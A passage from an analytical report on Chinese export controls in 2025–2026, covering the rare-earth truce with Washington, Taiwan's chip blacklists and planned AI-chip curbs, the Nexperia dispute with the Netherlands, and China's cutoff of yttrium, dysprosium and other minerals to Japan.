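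MOFCOM would have struggled to check what a Japanese motor contained, so enforcement would probably have depended on the statements that sellers had to pass down the supply chain, and on companies' fear of losing Chinese materials if they lied. Like the gallium applications, these statements would also have shown Beijing which factories depended on which Chinese inputs.

### What the truce suspended

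Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea in October 2025, and China suspended the October rules on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025). The clauses on foreign-made goods had been due to start more than three weeks later, so only the part on goods made in China ever applied, for about a month. There is therefore no record of how MOFCOM would have treated chipmakers' applications or whether foreign companies would have complied.

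| Chinese measure | Who needs permission or is barred | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Buyers in the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 ban on dual-use sales to the military | American military users | In force |
| April 2025 licences on seven rare earths | Exporters in China, for all destinations | In force |
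| October 2025 rules on rare-earth goods | Companies outside mainland China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce thus left China still able to slow rare-earth shipments to any country. The October rules it suspended were mostly a threat. American officials kept complaining about deliveries, and before the Shenzhen summit the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, asked Vice-Premier He Lifeng for concrete steps to increase supplies.

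The truce was due to expire in November 2026, but after a summit in September the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. Greer said Washington regards such extensions as "compliance periods", according to Arab News. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, said the Americans wanted a short extension because they were anxious about supplies of rare-earth magnets, and that Beijing would have preferred a longer one. The short deadline is therefore weak evidence that China was trying to increase its pressure, but it means the October rules could return within weeks if the two sides fall out.

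On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in third countries to use accelerators they could not buy. Under the new rule, exporters need permission to send advanced chips to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to the Taiwanese economics ministry, cited in United Daily News (2026). The United States also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and narrowed an exemption for approved chip factories, which no longer applies if the chip's designer is based in China or one of those five countries. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

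MOFCOM replied that China would "take countermeasures to firmly safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. It did not say which countermeasures it would take. The wording closely follows the grounds for action in China's trade laws and would cover almost any measure available to the ministry.

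EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to maintain the truce and discussed about $60 billion in tariff reductions. Both reports can be correct if the leaders discussed the reductions without concluding a deal. Despite its threat of countermeasures, China extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban five days later.

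### Taiwan's blacklisting of Huawei and SMIC

In mid-June 2025 Taiwan added 601 entities to its list of restricted buyers, including Huawei, which designs AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures them. Taiwan cited weapons proliferation and national security. Taiwanese companies have since needed a government permit to export to either. The Diplomat's *Taiwan Adds New Export Controls on China's Chip Industry* (2025) describes the decision as a shift from being a neutral supplier to being a government willing to use its position in the chip industry.

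The listing had little immediate effect on China. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of American restrictions, and experts called the new listing largely symbolic (Liu, 2025, *Taiwan puts companies behind China's AI ambitions on export control list*). One of them, Min-yen Chiang of a government-funded think tank in Taipei, said that Taiwan was only the second government, after the United States, to list the two companies publicly.

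Taiwan also had an enforcement problem. In late 2024, investigators had reportedly found TSMC-made chips inside a Huawei AI processor, possibly diverted from Sophgo, another Chinese customer. Washington was investigating, and TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more. The blacklist therefore helped reassure Washington, although a market analyst told Liu it was not a direct response to the incident.

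China's foreign ministry accused Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". The Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's relations with the island, promised strong measures to protect normal trade across the strait.

### The eight Taiwanese entities

On 9 July 2025, less than four weeks after Taiwan's decision, MOFCOM put eight Taiwanese entities on its export control list. Chinese exporters had to immediately stop shipping dual-use items to them. These were the first listings of entities outside the United States, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls. The list had previously contained 71 entries, and China had suspended restrictions on 28 of them during trade talks with Washington.

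Of the eight on the list, Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation builds military aircraft, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology develops missiles and other weapons for the government, and CSBC, Jong Shyn and Lungteh build naval vessels. The others are GEOSAT Aerospace & Technology, JC Technology and Gong Wei. The list did not include TSMC or Taiwan's other chipmakers.

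The listed companies expected little damage. Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation said it used no mainland parts in its military programmes and was looking for other suppliers for its civilian business. CSBC bought defence equipment mainly from Europe and the United States, and commercial ship parts mainly from Japan and South Korea. Lungteh said it could easily replace its mainland purchases. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan unfazed as China puts 8 Taiwanese firms on export control list* (2025) also reported that scholars expected no significant effect on the companies' operations.

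The restrictions on the eight listed Taiwanese firms may also reach suppliers outside China. CISTEC warned Japanese exporters to take great care with goods for Taiwan that contain Chinese minerals, because China's commerce ministry had said that no exporter could ignore the ban. The October rules would have made this reach much clearer, since the ministry would in principle have refused permits for foreign-made rare-earth goods going to any of the eight.

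It is uncertain whether China was responding to the blacklisting of Huawei and SMIC. The short interval, the earlier promise of strong measures and both governments' use of an export blacklist suggest that it was. But MOFCOM said the entities had "deliberately cooperated with 'Taiwan independence' separatist forces" (Zhang, 2025, *8 Taiwan entities added to export control list*). The Taiwan Affairs Office linked the decision to President Lai Ching-te's conduct since taking office and called it a warning to separatists. The choice of weapons makers fits that explanation better than it fits a dispute over chips.

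In July 2026 MOFCOM listed 14 EU entities and called the step a response to the EU's sanctions on 14 entities from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. Some of the European companies worked in semiconductors. China's listing of Taiwanese firms was less clearly retaliatory, because China did not name chips as the reason or match the number or industry of the blacklisted companies. The blacklisting may have influenced the timing, but the available evidence doesn't show that it caused the listing.

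China had good reason to leave Taiwanese chipmakers alone. Mainland customers provided only 7 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Times (2026), so losing them would have done the company limited harm, while those customers would have lost a supplier they could not easily replace. Withholding materials could have hurt TSMC far more, but it would also have interrupted chip supplies to Chinese electronics factories and companies around the world.

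### Taiwan's plan to control AI chips for all mainland buyers

Taiwan is now preparing a much broader restriction. The blacklist covers named companies, but unauthorised exports of AI chips to other mainland buyers are not a crime in Taiwan. So when the authorities detained suspected AI chip smugglers in May 2026, the first known case of its kind, they had to accuse them of falsifying documents. The new controls would apply to all mainland customers and would probably cover chips above a set level of processing power, according to the Bloomberg report *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026).

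The plan is part of a trade agreement that Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026. The agreement cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. Taiwan promised to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing products from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also agreed to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule.

In an interview on 12 October, Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin said Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. He gave no starting date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Offenders could face up to five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

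The economics ministry confirmed on 2 November that it was studying the controls, and a parliamentary committee held a hearing on the relevant articles of the Foreign Trade Act that day, United Daily News reported. On 6 December the ministry was still studying them and consulting industry, according to NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site. The controls had therefore not taken effect, and the government had not settled the details despite the minister's firm statement in October.

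Taiwan has hesitated to impose new controls for reasons besides fear of Beijing. Its companies assemble many of the world's AI servers, and its leaders are uneasy about restricting such an important industry. In 2025 the government limited chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over Taiwan's office there, then reversed the decision after two days. New controls would also raise companies' costs of checking customers and shipments.

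So far Beijing has answered the plan with criticism and invitations. In June 2026 Chen Binhua of the Taiwan Affairs Office accused the DPP of "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" and said that controls would damage Taiwan's own chip industry, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). Chen also invited Taiwanese businesses to invest on the mainland. On 4 November Zhu Fenglian, another spokesperson for the office, said that no blockade could stop the mainland's development and promised better conditions for cooperation between the two sides' chip industries, United Daily News reported. Neither spokesperson threatened a specific penalty. Less than two weeks after Zhu's remarks, MOFCOM promised countermeasures against the new American rule.

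The milder response to Taiwan partly reflects how little the plan would change existing restrictions. American rules already forbid selling advanced Nvidia chips to China without Washington's permission, so Taiwan's plan would mainly make those rules easier to enforce. Beijing also wants to attract Taiwanese chip companies, and open threats could deter them. But in June 2025 Beijing also responded only verbally before listing the eight entities in July, so its restraint while Taiwan drafts the controls is a poor guide to what it will do if they take effect.

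## The export ban on Nexperia's chips and the dispute with the Netherlands, 2025–2026

In October 2025 China stopped the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia from exporting chips that it finishes in China. Later that month, European carmakers warned that they might have to close factories. The dispute began when the Dutch government and a Dutch court intervened in Nexperia, which belongs to a Chinese group. An export control did not set it off, and China had barely punished the Netherlands for joining the chip equipment controls in 2023.

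### What Nexperia makes and who owns it

Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips that switch and regulate electric current in cars, phones and industrial machines. It ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Its revenue in 2024 was $2.06 billion, so the average product sold for less than two cents. The industry calls these legacy chips because factories make them with older processes and they do little computing.

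Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips. Wingtech, a technology group from Shenzhen, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into single chips, package them and test them. Packaging generally takes more labour than making wafers, which is probably why Nexperia does it in Asia, where many electronics manufacturers are also close by. More than 70 per cent of its chips pass through China for this work, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026). The European factories therefore could not deliver most of their output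 without the Chinese plants, which in turn had nothing to package without European wafers.

### The Dutch order and the court's measures

In December 2024 the United States put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the companies named. On 29 September 2025 it extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The new rule would apply to Nexperia after 60 days.

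The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law unused since 1952. He gave his reasons in a letter to parliament dated 14 October, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded and controls Wingtech, was allegedly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own outside the group. The ministry's second letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 19 November, added that there were plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and laboratories once the transfer had gone far enough.

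The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or survival. It applied for at most a year and allowed normal production and exports to continue. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) described it as aimed at one company's management, not at any other country. Karremans kept the order secret until 12 October, when others disclosed it.

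On 1 October, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over company management, to investigate the firm. The court took its first measures the same day and ruled on them on 7 October after an emergency hearing, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026). It suspended Zhang, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but lost voting control.

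The Dutch state's order and the court's measures together took control of Nexperia away from its Chinese owner, with the court's measures having the larger effect. Newspapers generally wrote that the state had seized the company. Karremans rejected this and told parliament that the state had become only a supervisor with power to stop harmful decisions, which is accurate about the order alone.

Accounts differ on how far Washington influenced the Dutch. Karremans told parliament that he had not consulted any country or acted on instructions from one. Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) confirms that The Hague was seeking such an exemption. The coming American rule thus gave the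 Dutch a further reason to want Zhang removed. But the complaints about Zhang came from the company's own directors, and the court has twice found valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia was run, so the rule does not make those complaints a pretext.

### The ban of 4 October and what triggered it

On 4 October MOFCOM prohibited Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components and sub-assemblies made in China. Chinese officials told the Dutch government that the plants could still deliver to customers under licence. But Karremans reported that nobody knew how the licensing would work in practice, and that long waits left customers short of chips.

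Tan thinks the ban was probably a response to the change in American export controls. Bloomberg's *China Puts Export Controls on Nexperia After Dutch Takeover* (2025) presented it as retaliation against the Dutch, and the evidence favours Bloomberg's account. The American rule affected the subsidiaries of every listed company, while the ban covered Nexperia alone and came four days after the Dutch order. MOFCOM's later demands concerned control of the company. It asked for the complete withdrawal of the order and called the court's ruling a key obstacle.

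China was therefore reacting to Dutch intervention in a Chinese-owned firm. The Netherlands had not restricted any sale to China, and its order required Nexperia's exports to continue. The case is good evidence of how fast China can hurt a producer state, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a chip restriction. Beijing was defending a Chinese investor's property, which would not be at stake if a government merely limited the output of its own factories.

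The Dutch government told members of parliament that it had considered several scenarios beforehand and designed the order so that production and exports could continue. This limited disruption from the order itself but did not help once China stopped the exports.

### Why the ban worked so fast

By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning of imminent factory closures. In 2010, by contrast, Japanese manufacturers often held several months' stock of rare earths.

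Chips that cost two cents each are easy to store but also easy to overlook, because a carmaker usually buys them inside finished parts, such as lighting units or airbag controllers, and may not know whose transistor is in each one. Manufacturers also commonly keep stocks low to save money. The speed of the warnings suggests that many had only a few weeks' supply of at least some Nexperia parts. The shortage mattered despite the chips' low price because a carmaker cannot sell a car that lacks even one transistor.

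Nexperia's market share was just under 10 per cent and other companies make similar components, but carmakers could not switch quickly. Tan explains that chips for cars must meet exceptionally high reliability standards, so a manufacturer cannot simply fit an uncertified alternative. By Tan's account, European carmakers did not find a workaround until January 2026. Nexperia's Malaysian and Philippine plants kept running throughout, but they could not take over most of the company's packaging at short notice.

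The evidence of lost production is solid. Karremans told parliament that production had come to a standstill at some companies. Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, and Mercedes-Benz was among those searching for other suppliers. Nobody quoted gives a total for the cars that went unbuilt, so the damage cannot be compared with the estimates for the Korean boycott.

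### The exemptions and the missing wafers

Trump and Xi reached their truce at the end of October, and the United States agreed to delay its 50 per cent rule for a year. On 1 November China's commerce ministry announced that it would exempt exports that met its criteria, DW reported. Xinhua's *China approves semiconductor export license applications of qualified Chinese exporters* (2025) reported the first approvals on 6 November. The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025) reported that by 9 November the exemption covered civilian use, which the ministry did not define. By then, German and Japanese companies had again received Chinese-made chips.

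The strictest phase of the ban lasted about four weeks. China kept the licensing requirement and with it the power to stop deliveries again, as it had with gallium.

Supplies did not return to normal, because Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese unit were in dispute. Around the end of October, headquarters stopped sending wafers to the company's plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The Chinese unit called this irresponsible and claimed that headquarters owed it more than 1 billion yuan ($140 million), according to China Daily. Nexperia replied in a later *Update on company developments* (2025) that the Chinese unit was the one refusing to pay, had opened unauthorised bank accounts and was ignoring lawful instructions. Headquarters also estimated that the Dongguan plant had enough wafers and finished products for several months.

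Outsiders cannot determine who owed whom. The wafer dispute also hurt China. Media reports described low wafer stocks in Dongguan and chip shortages at both Chinese and foreign carmakers. When MOFCOM had to comment on these reports, it said its exemptions had created the conditions for stable supply and again blamed the Dutch. Meanwhile, Nexperia's headquarters sold wafers directly to customers, who had to arrange the packaging themselves.

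### Whether the Netherlands gave in

Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, less than seven weeks after the ban began. The move was partly a concession. Dutch and Chinese officials had just held two days of talks in Beijing, and Karremans told parliament that the suspension would help the talks progress. He also made the decision because he expected China to keep granting export licences to companies in Europe and elsewhere, and deliveries to follow.

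There are several reasons not to call the suspension a surrender. China had begun granting exemptions more than two weeks earlier, while the order was still fully in force, so the suspension did not lead to the first deliveries. The truce with Washington probably did more to bring them about. The order would also have ended by the autumn of 2026 anyway. Karremans suspended it but did not withdraw it, and Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

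Above all, the court's measures remained in force. On the day the government suspended its order, Nexperia pointed out that Zhang was still suspended and that the administrator still held Wingtech's votes. Wingtech complained that it had not regained full control, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*. Karremans acknowledged that the court's measures made it easier to suspend the order. The government could do so at little risk because the court was already preventing most of what the order was meant to prevent.

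MOFCOM welcomed the suspension only as "a first step in the right direction". At the end of December, it was still demanding that the Dutch correct their conduct, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept all its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* gives two main grounds: careless handling of a conflict of interest, and indications that Zhang, under the threat of sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation. The court added that the minister's order played no role in its decision. Beijing disputes the court's independence and says that the economics ministry pushed for the October ruling. The directors brought the case, though the Dutch state joined it as an interested party to explain its order.

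The Netherlands therefore gave up an emergency power that it no longer urgently needed, and China did not get its investor back in charge. An advocate-general has since advised the Dutch Supreme Court to let five of the Enterprise Chamber's rulings stand, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*. Dutch ministers could truthfully tell Beijing that they had no power to undo the court's measures. A state whose ministers could overrule its courts might have found the same bargain harder.

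### Two companies in practice

Nexperia now operates as two businesses, although no one has formally divided it. It lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, including important packaging plants, and stopped including them in its accounts from 1 October 2025. One-off losses for the year came to $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). They include $308 million for the loss of the subsidiaries and $448 million for a fall in goodwill, the value on Nexperia's books beyond its identifiable assets.

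These accounting losses do not measure lost sales. Revenue in 2025 fell by only 1 per cent, to $2.04 billion. The effect on sales is clearer in 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $389 million, up 9.3 per cent on the previous quarter but about 25 per cent below the quarterly average for 2025. Nexperia is expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers to replace the capacity it lost in China.

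The Chinese business has had to replace its European wafers. In August 2026 its top executive announced that it had begun mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the wafer cutoff, according to the Chinese state media report *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026). Carmakers would presumably still have to approve chips made from the new wafers. In *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, Li (2026) expects the Chinese and European supply chains to become increasingly separate.

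Wingtech has fared worse than either half of Nexperia. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue fell by 93 per cent, to 2.1 billion yuan, and it lost 623 million yuan, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. By mid-November its shares had fallen by more than 70 per cent since January. The export ban put pressure on the Dutch but did not protect Wingtech, on whose behalf Beijing was complaining.

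The conflict has since moved mainly into the courts:

| Date in 2026 | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | Dongguan | Wingtech sues Nexperia and three of its managers for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) |
| August | Dongguan | The court freezes Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan |
| 2 November | Dongguan | The court issues an order that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia selling assets or intellectual property |
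| 2 November | The Hague | A court bars Nexperia's Chinese unit from using, within the EU, a Chinese judgment that limits Nexperia's intellectual property rights |
| Early November | Netherlands | Nexperia claims $2 billion from Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang |
| 11 November | Amsterdam | The Enterprise Chamber forbids Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia's business |

Wingtech's lawsuit relies on China's anti-sanctions legislation. The company accuses Nexperia and the three managers of cooperating with "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch government, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). The defendants had little choice, because Dutch law required them to follow the order.

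The freeze covers shares in the five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that it did not affect daily operations, since headquarters no longer controlled those companies. The freeze could still make them harder to sell or reorganise. Nexperia's own claim is for harm caused by the Chinese unit operating outside its control since October 2025 (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

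The November ruling in Amsterdam is the most far-reaching. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes it largely from Wingtech's filings to the Shanghai stock exchange. The court gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. One of them demanded all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company free of charge unless the Dutch investigation ended. The court also barred Wingtech from using the Dongguan order of 2 November to block sales of assets or the search for a long-term solution. Most violations carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total.

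Wingtech rejects the ruling and plans to appeal. According to Global Times, it argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China and has warned that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable under Chinese law. A company or bank that deals with Nexperia could therefore face legal risk in China for doing what a Dutch court allows.

The officials appointed by the Dutch court may now look for investors to take a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says they privately proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest, a plan it called expropriation. The officials deny seeking to divide the company and say Wingtech has misrepresented confidential talks. They also argue that Wingtech and the local managers have already separated the Chinese business. The court's investigation could last until August 2029, so its temporary measures may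 remain in place for years.

The two governments have been less hostile than the two companies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited Beijing in July 2026 and considered the Nexperia dispute settled between the governments, according to NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026). The Dongguan court froze the assets the following month. It is unknown whether Chinese officials were involved in the freeze, but Wingtech's lawsuit lets the pressure continue without a new MOFCOM measure.

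### ASML and the Dutch machine controls

ASML is a much more valuable Dutch company than Nexperia, yet there is no sign that China retaliated against it during the dispute. The likely reason is that Chinese chip factories depend on ASML's machines, a dependence that also protected the company in 2023. Nexperia, by contrast, had packaging plants in China, and the Chinese government could stop their exports with a single notice.

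The Netherlands kept tightening its machine controls after 2023, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for more types of measuring and inspection equipment. China began requiring licences for rare-earth exports in the same week, but the requirement applied to every destination, so it is poor evidence of a response to the Netherlands. China is not known to have taken any separate measure against the Netherlands over the new Dutch rules. China's October 2025 rules on foreign-made rare-earth goods were also general, and the clauses that could have affected ASML's suppliers never took effect.

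In June 2026 Sjoerdsma signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. That same week the Dutch were lobbying Washington against a bill that would let the United States block sales of some ASML machines to China, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). About two weeks later the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, received Sjoerdsma in Beijing. The agenda included ASML and Nexperia, and Sjoerdsma said Wang also wanted to end the disputes.

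That meeting evidently went ahead even though the Netherlands had joined the alliance. This is only modest evidence of Chinese tolerance, since two weeks is a short time and the friendly account comes from one side. Pax Silica also did not require the Netherlands to stop any particular sale to China. Beijing also had a reason to be patient, because the Dutch government was arguing in Washington for ASML's right to keep selling to Chinese factories. Punishing the Netherlands would have weakened one of the few allied governments making that case.

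## The cut in chipmaking inputs to Japan, 2025–2026

In November 2025, while Dutch and Chinese officials were still negotiating over Nexperia, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in the Japanese parliament that Japan's forces might act if China attacked Taiwan. Her remark set off a larger dispute. Over the next year China discouraged its citizens from visiting Japan, stopped buying Japanese seafood and almost ended its shipments of several metals that Japanese industry needs, including one that protects the inside of chipmaking machines. China had also held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, for five to ten weeks, but this time it has shipped almost none of some materials for most of a year.

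### What Takaichi said

Jiji Press's *China Launches Antidumping Probe on Japanese Compound* reports that on 7 November 2025 Takaichi told a parliamentary committee that an emergency around Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and so allow it to exercise collective self-defence. Collective self-defence means using force to help an ally under attack, in this case the United States. Japanese law permits it only if the attack also threatens Japan's survival.

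Japanese governments had long held this view, but earlier prime ministers had avoided stating it in public, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi shakes hands with Takaichi as ties remain strained* explains. Takaichi announced no new law, deployment or trade measure. China was therefore responding to a statement, whereas South Korea had agreed to host a missile system and the Dutch had intervened in a Chinese-owned company. Chip policy played no visible part. Japan had controlled exports of chipmaking machines since 2023, but MOFCOM blamed its January export ban on Japan's leader "hinting at the possibility of armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait".

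### From travel warnings to an export ban

Beijing demanded a retraction on 13 November and cautioned its citizens against visiting Japan the next day. On 19 November it told Tokyo that Japan's procedures for seafood imports were insufficient, which suggested a new blanket ban only months after China had partly lifted the old one. Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* gives these dates. The travel and seafood measures both kept Japanese sellers from Chinese customers, as the boycott of South Korea had, and neither affected the chip industry.

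MOFCOM issued its first formal order in the dispute on 6 January 2026, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. The order took effect the same day and bans the export of any dual-use item to Japanese military users, for Japanese military purposes, or for any other user or use that could strengthen Japan's military. A company in a third country that passes Chinese dual-use goods to a forbidden recipient in Japan is also liable under Chinese law.

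On 24 February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities on its export control list, including units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and another 20 on its watchlist. China had never before published names on the watchlist, according to JETRO. Exporters to the watchlisted companies lose the general licence and the 45-day limit on decisions, and must submit a risk assessment and a written pledge that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military.

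MOFCOM doubled both lists at the end of June. The additions to the control list, reproduced in Yangtse Evening Post's *商务部：将20家日本实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), include the National Institute for Defense Studies, three government research centres for military equipment, and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. None of Japan's large chipmakers or makers of chipmaking machines is among them. As of 1 December 2026, the two lists contained 80 Japanese entities, according to the Chinese law firm Anli Partners' *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026).

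China also acted against individuals. JETRO reports that it used its anti-sanctions law against a former senior officer of Japan's armed forces in December 2025 and a member of its parliament in March 2026. In May, Chinese authorities detained two Japanese employees of the Fuji Electric group, accusing them of trying to take rare-earth products out of China.

### Which materials stopped

The cut is clearest in yttrium. China exported 887 tonnes of it to Japan in the first nine months of 2025 and 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%*. China's total yttrium exports fell by only 26 per cent, to 934 tonnes, and shipments to Germany and South Korea rose.

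A general shortage cannot explain why Japan lost 869 tonnes, since China's total exports fell by only about 328. The 2026 total of 934 tonnes was 26 per cent lower than a year earlier, which implies that China exported about 1,262 tonnes in the same months of 2025. Japan took 887 of those, or 70 per cent, and all other countries together took about 375. In 2026 Japan's share fell to 2 per cent, while sales to the other countries more than doubled to 916 tonnes. Some of that growth was a recovery, since the licences of April 2025 had held down sales to other buyers, especially Americans.

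Trends differed for other materials. The table combines Chinese customs figures from Lianhe Zaobao, Hindustan Times, Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* and China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

| Material | Typical use | Chinese exports to Japan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide | Protective coatings | 18 tonnes from January to September, down 98% |
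| Dysprosium and terbium | Magnets that must work at high temperatures | None from January to June; tiny amounts in September |
| Gallium | Radio and power chips | No exports of some products from January to April; none at all in June |
| Tungsten | Cutting tools, wiring in chips | No exports of some products from February; unwrought metal down 94.7% in August |
| Molybdenum powder | Missile parts | None since January, in data published by July |
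| Rare-earth magnets | Motors | 1,564 tonnes from January to September, down 4% |
| Germanium | Infrared lenses, optical fibre | Little change, in data published by July |
| Natural graphite | Batteries | Little change at first; flake graphite down 36.5% in August |

The cutoff began before China published its ban. China exported no dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan from November 2025 to May 2026, and hardly any yttrium oxide from December, according to *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, a Reuters article in The Spokesman-Review. Exporters of all three had needed licences since April 2025, so officials could stop shipments by not approving applications. The dysprosium trade is small enough that a month without exports might be chance, but the fall in yttrium is harder to explain that way because Japan had been receiving almost 100 tonnes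 a month.

Japanese import statistics include some supplies missing from Chinese customs data. In the first half of 2026, Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials from all sources, 82 per cent less than before the restrictions, and 204 tonnes of yttrium, a fall of 74 per cent. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) reports these figures from Japan's finance ministry. No dysprosium arrived from China in January, February, May or June, which implies that some did in March and April, although Chinese customs recorded none. Goods may have been in transit, or the two countries may count different products.

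Nearly all of the 204 tonnes of yttrium must have been shipped from outside China. Japanese buyers found it in 12 other countries and regions, according to the mining magazine Skillings. Few plants outside China refine yttrium, so some of it was probably Chinese material that had passed through another country. Much of the supply Japan got from Vietnam after 2010 probably also originated in China. China's rule on resale makes this trade riskier than it was then.

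Magnet shipments fell by 35 per cent between April and May, and in July they were 52 per cent lower than a year earlier, yet the nine-month total was almost normal. That customs total includes ordinary neodymium magnets, which the April 2025 licences do not cover, so it could hide a shortage of heat-resistant magnets. The near-normal total therefore does not prove that officials treated magnets leniently.

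### A military ban that reached civilian buyers

As written, the January order does not restrict civilian trade. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in October that its purpose was to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. In Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions*, Chinese academic Lü Chao accused Japan of confusing limits on military goods with China's wider rare-earth licensing.

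The trade data contradict this. Armed forces and weapons makers could hardly have accounted for 98 per cent of Japan's yttrium purchases, because Japanese industry uses so much of it in chipmaking and other civilian work. The order's wording helps explain how it could affect civilian companies. MOFCOM has not defined who counts as a Japanese military user or which uses "could contribute to enhancing" military capabilities. JETRO notes that China's December 2024 ban on sales to the American military did not include that phrase. Officials could apply it to a civilian company that makes a part containing a Chinese metal for someone else's weapon, or even one that uses the metal only in the production process. Many Japanese electronics groups sell to both civilian and military buyers, so the phrase could cover much of the industry.

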